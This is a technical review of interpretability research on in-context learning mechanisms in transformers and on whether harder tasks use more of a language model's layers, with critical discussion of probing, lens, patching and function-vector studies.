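| Strategy | Calculation | Probability that B is next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so each gets half the weight | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | Four switches favour the switching chain by $0.9^4$ to $0.1^4$, or 6,561 to 1 | 0.90 |
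| Unigram inference | Two of the five states are B | 0.40 |
| Bigram inference | B followed A both times, which gives (2+1)/(2+2) after adding one imaginary count per state | 0.75 |

Bigram retrieval works best on sequences from the training chains, and bigram inference on sequences from new ones. The strategy that matched a network's predictions depended on the number of chains, the amount of training and the prompt length. With 128 chains, the network started to use bigram inference after about 600 training steps. Its predictions for new chains later got worse again as it moved towards retrieval.

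The effect of prompt length is most relevant here because it can appear in one network with fixed weights. Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the predictions almost exactly, which suggests that a network can combine several of them. To test whether the network used bigrams, they shuffled the states in the prompt and checked whether the predictions changed. This test shows which information the network uses, but not which components use it, and they describe their evidence about the components as preliminary.

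### An induction head or a task vector

Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuits behind these four strategies in the same kind of network. They replaced the signal on one connection between blocks with its average value, measured how much the prediction changed, and repeated this for every connection. The resulting circuits were:

- **Unigram inference:** the first attention block averages over the sequence, and the first feedforward block turns the average into a prediction.
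- **Unigram retrieval:** the first attention block does the same averaging, and the two feedforward blocks combine the result with the current state to recall a chain's probabilities.
- **Bigram inference:** the two attention blocks form an induction head.
- **Bigram retrieval:** both layers form what the paper calls a task recognition head.

The task recognition head computes

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

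The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $g(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention block averages these vectors into a task vector $\varphi_n$, and the second feedforward block $\psi$ combines it with the current state $s_n$ to produce the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$. The encoding $g$ has to be nonlinear, because if it just added a code for each state in the pair, the average would depend almost entirely on how often each state occurs, and ABABABAB would be nearly indistinguishable from AAAABBBB.

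To test this causally, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it into the network as it processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted the next state using the first chain's probabilities. A similar patch worked for unigram retrieval.

The number of training chains largely determined which mechanism the network learned. Below about 94 chains, it memorised them before an induction head could form. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, an induction head formed first, and retrieval eventually replaced it. Above the upper threshold, the network probably couldn't store enough chains, so it kept the induction head. That threshold is an extrapolation, and a second method gave a value closer to 5,000.

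The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the network learns an induction head compared with how quickly it memorises the chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed down the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. The task alone doesn't determine the algorithm, because of 64 networks trained with 94 chains from different random starting points, some developed an induction head and others never did.

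These mechanisms dominated at different stages of training or in networks trained on different numbers of chains. The experiments don't show a fully trained network using an induction head for one prompt and a task recognition head for another.

Networks with different mechanisms can make similar predictions. In a simplified network that couldn't form an induction head, the task recognition head also learned to predict new chains almost optimally. This required many training chains and a task vector with about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all the transition probabilities between ten states. Someone comparing only predictions would conclude that this network and one with an induction head use the same strategy.

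### Several mechanisms in one network

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of several mechanisms in one trained network. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on algebraic facts such as "pf = e". The letters stand for elements of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third according to certain rules. Their meanings change with every prompt, so the network has to infer them from the facts in the prompt.

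Consider a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2, written as e, p and f, where the operation is addition. Then "pp =" should give f, because 1 + 1 = 2. The network has three main ways to find such answers:

- **Copying:** if "pp = f" appears earlier, the network copies f. It can also answer "pf =" by copying from "fp = e", which works when the order of the two elements doesn't matter.
- **Identity recognition:** the fact "ef = f" reveals that e leaves other elements unchanged, so the answer to "ep =" is p.
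- **Cancellation:** if the prompt contains "pe = p" and "pf = e", the answer to "pp =" can't be p or e, because combining p with different elements must give different results. Only f is left.

Todd and colleagues intervened on each mechanism. For copying, they moved the output of one attention head in the last layer from a prompt with a repeated fact into a prompt without one. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also handled facts with the letters reversed, with an average effect of 0.48.

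For identity recognition, they found that one head raises the scores of both letters in the query, while the copying head lowers the score of the identity. They then pushed the last attention block's output in the direction that separates queries containing the identity from other queries. On a query without the identity, this made the network favour both of the query's letters about equally. When they also added a false fact presenting one of the letters as the identity, the network suppressed that letter.

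For cancellation, they searched the last attention block's output for a 16-dimensional subspace that holds the set of possible answers. Swapping its contents between prompts produced the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. They had optimised the subspace for this outcome, so the result is weaker evidence than moving the output of an entire head. But separate probes could also decode which letters belonged to the set from the subspace.

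Here the mechanisms coexist, and the facts in the prompt determine which one produces the answer. With 50 facts in the prompt, accuracy was 97% or higher on the prompts designed for each mechanism, except those that required chaining several facts together. Accuracy on those was about 60%, so the network had only partly learned that method.

All these interventions were on the last attention block, so the three mechanisms write their results to the residual stream in the same layer. They could still differ in how much computation they need from earlier layers. They also share components, since the copying head helps with identity recognition. The number of algorithms in the network therefore depends partly on how one separates them.

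### Bayesian inference as a common description

These results are compatible with a single account at a more abstract level. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe both memorising and generalising as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian predictor considers every possible task $w$, weights it by its probability given the prompt $s$, and averages the predictions:

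$$P(\text{next} \mid s) = \sum_w p(w \mid s)\, P(\text{next} \mid w, s)$$

The two strategies differ only in the prior, the probability a predictor assigns to each task before processing the prompt. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole range from which those tasks came, so the sum over tasks becomes an integral.

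Suppose the training tasks are two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 60%. After three red balls in a row, the memorising predictor gives a 59% chance that the next ball is red, while a generalising predictor that starts by treating every proportion of red as equally likely gives 80%. Park and colleagues likewise note that retrieval and inference are both Bayesian, with different priors.

Wurgaft and colleagues model a trained network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weighting depends on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. With three fitted parameters and no access to the networks' weights, the model closely predicted the outputs of transformers trained on urn, linear regression and classification tasks, including in conditions the researchers had not used for fitting.

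This is a substantial unification, but it concerns what networks compute, not how they compute it. Akyürek and colleagues draw this distinction using the levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. If training minimises the expected prediction error, the best possible output is the Bayesian one, whichever circuit produces it, so networks that produce it don't necessarily share a mechanism. Similarly, the likelihood-ratio test is the best rule for both tasks in Chaudhry and Gadkari's experiment, but two networks can approximate it in different ways.

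### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues, in *Learning without training*, offer a general account of how a transformer block uses context. Let $a$ be the vector that a token's feedforward block would receive without the context, $a + \delta$ the vector it receives with the context, and $W$ the block's first weight matrix. Then

$$W(a+\delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

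The block therefore acts as though the context had changed its weights by $\Delta W$. This matrix has rank 1, meaning it is the product of one column and one row, and it is the smallest change with this effect. In blocks that add their output to the residual stream, the context also contributes a separate vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to all token positions, later blocks and layer normalisation, and checks it on small regression tasks.

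The equation holds for any $W$ and $\delta$ and any nonzero $a$, even in an untrained network. It applies equally to an induction head and a task recognition head, so it gives no way to distinguish them. $\Delta W$ also depends on $a$, which differs from token to token, so the equation does not give one updated set of weights for the whole prompt.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

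In-context learning could also rely on one mechanism if circuits that look different do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. An automated method removed connections that had little effect on the output and kept the rest as the circuit. It produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens at different levels of frequency, from rare to common.

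The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but circuits found for one kind of token also worked on the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between rare-token and common-token prompts also left the computation intact. Even repeated searches on the same kind of token found different connections, so the search method seems to cause much of the variation.

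A control experiment shows that the tests can detect real differences. The tests found two mechanisms in small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests could still miss very small differences, or differences inside a single component.

In these models, the readout also converged at later layers for rare tokens than for common ones (see the discussion of the tuned lens). The decoding depth therefore varied, but there was no reliable sign that the algorithm changed.

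In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found more variation within tasks. They created several versions of each of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then checked whether a circuit found on one version also worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions across three language models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

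One of the tasks gives the contents of several boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth item.

The 86 one-way transfers are ambiguous because one circuit might include everything the other needs plus some extra steps. The 7 failures in both directions are stronger evidence for different mechanisms. But Rai and colleagues calculated their noise margin by resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't cover variation between repeated circuit searches.

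The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Rai and colleagues, the circuits for sequence completion, the task closest to the copying task, transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. Mechanisms may be uniform for simple copying and more varied for tasks such as tracking the contents of boxes. Both papers also find that comparing circuits' connections is an unreliable test. In Rai and colleagues, circuits that transferred in both directions typically shared 54% of their connections, compared with 55% for those that transferred in only one direction.

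Finding one circuit also doesn't establish that there is one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about boxes, they found a single circuit that recovered 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the boxes. The circuit for each separate task failed on the other task's prompts, so the combined circuit almost certainly contained two mechanisms.

### What "universal" must mean

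The equation for implicit weight updates holds for every transformer block, so no experiment on a trained network could refute it. The Bayesian account can fail if a network's predictions don't match those of any plausible prior, but finding different circuits doesn't count against it. A testable claim about mechanisms has to specify which networks and tasks it covers and predict the results of interventions.

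Under one workable definition, an algorithm is universal across a set of tasks in a given network if the same components carry out the same steps on every task and only the information from the prompt changes. A circuit found on one task should then work on the others, and moving an intermediate result from one task's prompt into another's should produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The task recognition head largely meets this standard across the Markov chains it has memorised, because a task vector from one chain makes the network predict as if it were seeing that chain.

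The algebra network uses several mechanisms that share a head, so no single mechanism accounts for all in-context learning. Mechanisms also vary between networks, even ones trained on the same number of Markov chains. Chaudhry and Gadkari are therefore probably right that in-context learning has no universal algorithm at this level, but the best evidence comes from experiments other than theirs. Their networks were almost certainly trained separately for each task, so the intervention test doesn't directly apply to them.

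To test whether two tasks share an algorithm, a researcher could train one network on both, take its internal summary of the examples in a Task A prompt, and insert that summary into a run on a Task B prompt. If the network then classified the query with Task A's flat boundary, the two tasks would share the machinery that applies a boundary to a query. If disabling one set of components ruined performance only on Task A and disabling another ruined it only on Task B, the tasks would rely on different mechanisms. Neither result would show whether one task used more layers than the other.

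## Do language models settle easier tasks in earlier layers?

Researchers can compare many tasks within a single language model, and several studies report that answers to easy tasks become readable in earlier layers. Most of this evidence concerns decoding depth. Some of it also depends on how common the answer's tokens are or how the researchers decided which tasks were easy.

### Probing nine datasets

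Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the claim in *Exploring Concept Depth*. They trained linear probes at every layer of nine language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer two-choice questions from nine datasets. On statements about which country a city is in, probe accuracy rose sharply and approached 100%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated steps, accuracy did not reliably get above 70%. Jin and colleagues concluded that models process simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, if at all.

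They also measured difficulty separately by asking three other models the questions directly. But they based the final labels "easy" and "complex" on the probe curves, calling a dataset easy if accuracy jumped in the intermediate layers or levelled off in the shallow ones.

| Dataset | Question | Average accuracy of the three models | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is this film review positive? | 93.8% | Easy |
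| Cities | Is this city in this country? | 92.0% | Easy |
| STSA | Is this film review positive? | 91.2% | Easy |
| HateEval | Is this tweet hateful? | 76.4% | Easy |
| Counterfact | Is this factual statement true? | 71.3% | Complex |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps | 69.7% | Complex |
| Sarcasm | Is this headline sarcastic? | 66.0% | Easy |
| CommonClaim | Is this everyday claim true? | 64.9% | Easy |
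| Coinflip | Is the coin still heads up? | 59.2% | Complex |

The three models did worse on Sarcasm and CommonClaim than on two of the "complex" datasets. Jin and colleagues do report a significant correlation between the models' accuracy and the probe results. But if the layers are used to decide which datasets are easy, the conclusion that easy datasets need fewer layers is partly circular. A probe's accuracy can also level off early because the deeper layers contain nothing more it can use, which may be what happened with CommonClaim.

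Jin and colleagues' depth measure, the converging point, has two problems. They define it as the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3% from the layer before. If accuracy stays flat to the end, that is always the final layer, so they presumably meant the layer where the flat stretch begins. The datasets also differ in size, from 500 examples for Coinflip to 6,920 for STSA, and a probe with thousands of input features learns less reliably from 400 training examples than from 5,500.

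In one of their control experiments, they put a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of each text, and probe accuracy in Gemma-2B rose at later layers than before. The question was the same, so a concept that probes detect only in later layers isn't necessarily more complex.

### Early guesses of common words

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, compared tokens instead of datasets. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B; the last three have 32 layers. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens after every layer to read each model's top guess for the next token.

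In Pythia, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after layer 1, but only about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of these early guesses. It also replaced nearly all of the few layer-1 guesses from outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, and the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, so one of them is the best available guess.

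They then grouped the predicted tokens by part of speech, using 100,000 passages for each group. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, in both Pythia and Llama3-8B. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The order was similar when they instead recorded the last time a token moved up to a given rank.

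At layer 10, the top guess already matched the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. Gupta and colleagues present this as validating the earlier result. But they read the layer-10 guess with the same tuned lens, so any bias in the lens would affect both results.

### The head start of common words

A common word can rank first before the model has used any of the context. Suppose the passage is "Every boat left the", and the model eventually predicts "harbour". Say that "the" has an average probability of 5% and "harbour" 0.002%, and that after layer 5 the lens gives them 6% and 2%. "The" ranks higher, even though its probability is close to its average and the probability of "harbour" is a thousand times its average.

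One way to correct for this would be to compare a token's probability at layer $l$ with its average probability $\bar{p}_l$ at that layer:

$$g_l(w) = \log_2 \frac{p_l(w \mid \text{passage})}{\bar{p}_l(w)}$$

In the example, the gain is about 0.3 bits for "the" and 10 bits for "harbour". A ranking shows only that "harbour" has not yet reached the top.

In the first of two checks for a bias towards common tokens, Gupta and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many passages. Even at early layers, each token got about the same average probability as in the model's final output, so the lens doesn't inflate the probabilities of common tokens overall. However, a lens with no information about the passage would also pass this check if it always gave the average distribution, and its top token would always be a common one.

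For the second check, they trained a new lens with the token "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight. That token was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers. The early guesses are therefore unlikely to result from how often "the" appeared in the lens's training, but the check doesn't remove the head start. The logit lens can't resolve this because it is unreliable at early layers.

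The early guesses contain some information. About 20% of the common-token guesses at layer 1 are still the model's top prediction at the final layer. Always guessing "the" would probably be right less often, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text. Many function words can also be predicted from the token just before them, as "to" can be from "according", so some may need little computation.

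*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence that frequency matters by itself. In its copying task, the readout converged later for rare tokens than for common ones, although the same circuits worked for both. Showing that part of speech also matters would require comparing function words and content words that are equally common.

### Facts that take several tokens

Gupta and colleagues also studied factual questions with answers of one, two or three tokens, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which is completed by "New York City". One-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both models, and the remaining tokens did so in earlier layers. In Pythia, the three tokens of a three-token answer first became the top prediction around layers 27, 20 and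 12, respectively.

The later tokens of an answer are easier to predict than the earlier ones. Once the prompt includes "New York", a model needs little knowledge of the Statue of Liberty to continue with "City". Comparing early and late tokens is more informative than comparing datasets because the network and the kind of question stay the same.

But the averages come largely from different facts. The researchers kept only correct predictions, so for Pythia's two-token answers, the first-token average uses 353 prompts and the second-token average uses 2,085. More than 80% of the second-token prompts are missing from the first-token group. If the model got the first token wrong on these facts but could complete the answer once given that token, the two groups differ in more than token position. Measuring both positions on the same facts would avoid this.

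Gupta and colleagues suggest that the gap between one-token and longer answers arises because the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer, which makes its first token harder. Familiarity could also explain the gap. Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own token and split rare ones, so one-token answers are probably more familiar names on average.

If anticipating the rest of an answer delays its first token, we would expect the delay in wrong answers too. Gupta and colleagues' results for wrong answers partly test this explanation. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to find answers that stated an incorrect fact and mark where the fact ended. Later tokens still tended to appear in earlier layers than first tokens, but multi-token answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort,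 but they didn't test this.

### Gathering the options and choosing between them

A task can also contain an easy part and a hard part. Gupta and colleagues tested the models on four tasks with fixed answer options, giving them four example questions before each new one. The tasks included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative.

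The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the model appeared to choose between them in the second half. On MMLU, Pythia's top guess kept switching between letters, favoring A somewhat in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

An activation-patching experiment is evidence for the first of these two phases. The researchers copied the activation at the answer position from a run on a film review into the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The set of possible answers is therefore settled at the answer position by the layer where this change occurs.

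In three of the four models, the change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens did so only after the change, because other tokens ranked too high. "Neutral", which was not an option, was among the top two tokens for film reviews, and lower-case letters sometimes took the place of exam options. A readout that requires an exact set of tokens can therefore detect a change later than it happens in the model.

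The patch does not show when the model chooses between the options, which would take a patch between two exam questions with different correct letters. The rankings don't show it either, because the right letter could rank above the other three while all four are still far down the list. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* reported this pattern. The two studies used different measures, so both could be right about their models. But the apparent order, with the options first and the choice later, may be partly a result of using rankings, and the model may start to prefer one option earlier than the rankings suggest.

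### Compressing the examples, then answering

In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the geometry of the activations to look for the point where a model stops working out the task from the examples and starts applying it. Their main tests used DeepSeek-Coder-7B with 15 examples per prompt. The tasks included giving the next letter of the alphabet, capitalizing a letter and picking the first item of a list.

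At each layer, they collected the activation at the last position for 100 prompts per task. If the layer mainly represents the task, prompts for the same task should lie close together and prompts for different tasks far apart. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, they compute

$$\frac{\text{var}_t + \text{var}_{t'}}{2\,\|\bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t'}\|^2}$$

and add up the results over all pairs. Here $\text{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of a task's activations from their mean $\bar{h}_t$. For example, if the variances are 3 and 5 and the squared distance between the means is 16, the result is 0.25. If they are 20 and 28 and the squared distance is 24, it is 1.

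In DeepSeek-Coder and several other models, the measure fell through the earlier layers and then rose through the later ones. Jiang and colleagues call these two stages compression and expansion. During expansion, the representations of prompts for the same task move apart because the prompts have different answers. In the next-letter task, for example, the answer is d for c and y for x.

Jiang and colleagues took the activation from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a run on a query without any. This worked best at the most compressed layer, and the logit lens began to decode the correct answer only after that layer. The pattern was absent in an untrained network and when all the examples were wrong, so it depends on both training and informative examples.

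We can't tell from these results whether the turning point moves with the task. Jiang and colleagues plotted one curve for five letter tasks, one for five list tasks and one for all ten. All three had the same general shape, but each averages over pairs of tasks, so the turning points for, say, copying a letter and finding the letter two places on could differ by several layers without this being visible in the curves. One could separate the letter tasks by adding up only the pairs that include a given task, or by finding the best insertion layer for each task.

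### Where function vectors work

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that a model often compresses the examples in a prompt into a single vector, which determines how it handles the query. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced such vectors to a small number of attention heads.

They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Adding up the averages $\bar{a}_j^t$ of the heads with the largest effects gives the function vector for task $t$:

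$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contains ten heads, mostly in early-middle layers. The researchers then gave the models prompts with no examples and added $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms and past tenses, rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They tested only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect for every task.

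Other studies also place task information in the middle layers, though the location varies widely. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) used layer 12 of 18 in Gemma 1 2B. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1 70B find the word for a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The main directions of variation in its activations changed quickly up to about layers 36 to 40 and then stayed similar. Their interventions indicated that earlier attention heads build this shared representation and later layers use it to produce the answer.

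| Model | What the layer marks | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Function vector added | 9 of 28 | 32% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector added | 15 of 44 | 34% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector added | 26 of 80 | 33% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Task vector studied | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Shared representation becomes stable | 36–40 of 80 | 45–50% |

Tasks can need different numbers of layers even if the model represents task information at the same layers for all of them. A function vector only specifies what to do, and the layers after it have to produce the answer. For example, two tasks could both be identified by layer 9, but one could finish at layer 14 and the other at layer 25.

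The common location is also partly a result of the method. Todd, Li and colleagues chose the heads by their average effect over all tasks, which favours heads that many tasks share. They also used the same insertion layer for every task in their main comparison. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) selected the best layer separately for each task.

Function vectors could also be used to measure how many layers a model needs to carry out a task, by finding the last layer at which adding the task's vector still produces the right answer. If adding it after layer 15 works, the remaining layers are enough to apply the task, given what the earlier layers have already done with the query word. If another task's vector has to be added by layer 8, that task probably needs more layers between instruction and answer.

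Nadaf (2026) comes close to this in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which reports the best insertion layer for individual tasks. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer averaged 5.2 for naming a country's capital and 13.8 for forming the past tense. The logit lens first decoded some of the answers at layer 30 for capitals and layer 24 for past tenses. The gap between insertion and decoding was therefore about 25 layers for capitals and 10 for past tenses, which fits the idea that recalling a fact takes more layers than changing the form of a word.

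But the best insertion layer need not be the last one that works, and Nadaf took the lens readings from runs without the vector. The scoring also differed, because Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens score covered only the next token. In the base model, adding the vector at layer 4 raised accuracy on capitals to 88%, yet the correct token was among the lens's top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer, even with the vector added. The lens gives the model's actual output at the final layer, so a correct next token should have appeared there. The scoring difference probably explains much of this mismatch, and it makes the decoding depths for capitals unreliable.

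### What later layers do after an early answer

Pythia's remaining 27 layers may still be necessary when a determiner is already the top guess after layer 5. At layer 1, the model's top guess is usually a common token, and almost 80% of those guesses differ from its final prediction. Unless the early probabilities already separate the guesses that match the final prediction from those that don't, later layers have to use the context to determine which to keep, so a guess that stays the same can depend on those layers as much as one that changes.

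Removing layers gives more direct evidence about what a task needs. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) did this across several model families. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to given text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating answers. The pattern also varied with the model and the way of scoring. A model without its deep layers may be able to pick the right answer from a list but unable to write that answer itself.

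## Do harder versions of a task use more of a language model's layers?

Testing one model on easy and hard versions of the same kind of problem avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between tasks. If a hard problem takes a longer chain of dependent steps, we would expect the model to use more layers, unless it writes down the intermediate results.

Three studies tested this expectation. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of it in 2025, and neither did Hu, Zhou and Zhang later that year in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* In 2026, Curth and colleagues found limited signs of it in ordinary language models and clearer signs in models finetuned (trained further) on the task.

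### Hard mathematics and chains of facts

Csordás and colleagues first measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream, relative to the stream's size. These contributions stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially in the attention blocks, and rose again only in the last few layers. Near the middle, the layers also changed from mostly erasing information to mostly strengthening it, and the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final prediction. The researchers concluded that the second half mainly refines next-token probabilities.

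The same pattern appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 of them from seven families, including some that learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence instead of predicting the next part. In most of the 26, skipping a late layer barely affected later computation at other positions. ESM3 was an exception, because the layers with the weakest effects were mainly its earliest.

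Late layers that do little on average could still be important for hard problems. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect on later tokens of skipping layer $l$ at earlier tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by $e_l$. In a four-layer network, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3.

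The score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of mathematics problems sorted by difficulty, or with the number of facts on MQuAKE, whose questions chain together up to four facts. This was true of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and of three Qwen 3 models. The tests used 20 examples per level, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

They also erased the vector of one token at a time, at different layers, while Llama 3.1 8B worked on an arithmetic problem. If the model solved the problem step by step, it should stop needing the numbers for the first step at an earlier layer than the numbers for the last step. Instead, it needed all the tokens until about the middle of the network. The result was less clear for a question that chained two facts. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but again about the same number for every step.

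### Twelve models on three benchmarks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang tested Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, with 28 to 64 layers. Each size came as a base model, a model trained to follow instructions, and a model trained on long written-out reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AIME24 (competition mathematics). The effective depths come from the three cut-offs explained earlier, which use the average cosine, the distance between the lens's prediction and the final prediction, and the overlap between the top tokens of those two predictions.

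They concluded that effective depth was largely the same for all three tasks. Comparing their published depths model by model gives these counts:

| Rule | Everyday language → competition mathematics: deeper / same / shallower | School arithmetic → competition mathematics: deeper / same / shallower |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 7 / 5 / 0 | 3 / 5 / 4 |
| Distance from final prediction | 6 / 3 / 3 | 8 / 4 / 0 |
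| Overlap of top tokens | 1 / 7 / 4 | 2 / 9 / 1 |

Most of the changes are only one to three layers. The distance rule never gives a shallower depth for competition mathematics than for school arithmetic, which could point to a small effect. But one of its eight increases depends on the implausible depth of 1 for school arithmetic, and the overlap rule shows almost no change. The twelve models also aren't independent, because the versions of each size are closely related. These results rule out a large, consistent shift between the benchmarks, but a small one is still possible.

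Extra training on written-out reasoning didn't increase effective depth either. On competition mathematics, the cosine rule gave layer 46 for both the 32-billion-parameter base model and its DeepSeek version. Hu, Zhou and Zhang attribute the better reasoning to longer written answers, not to deeper computation for each token. However, the layer-removal tests in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* suggest that this kind of training changes how models depend on depth.

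### Family stories with two to ten relations

The family stories gave Curth and colleagues more control over difficulty. They used 100 test stories for each chain length, and the answer was always one of 14 words such as "aunt" or "grandson". They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

From about two-thirds of the way through each network, the logit lens gave most of the probability to family words. In most of the smaller models, accuracy under the lens began to rise at the same layer for every chain length and stayed low. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

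The researchers used activation patching to track how information about a single relation moved through the network. They started with stories containing only brothers and sisters, then changed one relation so that the correct answer became "uncle" or "aunt". In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer and, on average, also began to arrive at the last position at an earlier layer. In pretrained GPT-2 Large, however, it left at about the same layer and arrived at a later one.

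The researchers repeated the test on stories with all kinds of family relations. In longer stories, information still left the changed word earlier, but it no longer started reaching the last position earlier.

That difference matters because the stories about siblings allow a shortcut. A chain of siblings always leads to a sibling, and a single changed relation always makes the answer "uncle" or "aunt". A model could answer by detecting one unusual word and the person's gender, however long the chain is. The more varied stories leave less room for this shortcut, and the earlier arrival disappeared in them. Earlier arrival is therefore weak evidence that models use extra layers for longer chains of reasoning.

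### What finetuning changes

Curth and colleagues also finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories and gave them feedback only on the answer word. They compared two methods. Full finetuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. This experiment used $r = 16$, so correcting a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers applied LoRA only to the attention blocks.

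The table shows the results for models trained on chains of two to ten relations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

| | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| New stories with 2–10 relations | Solved | Solved |
| Stories with 11–15 relations | No loss of performance | Performance drops |
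| Perplexity of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text (15.6 before finetuning) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |
| Answers to harder stories readable later | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Harder stories use more layers to combine information across tokens | Yes | Yes, with more layers used overall |

LoRA didn't protect every model. The perplexity of the smallest Pythia model rose from 23.5 to over 1,000 even with LoRA.

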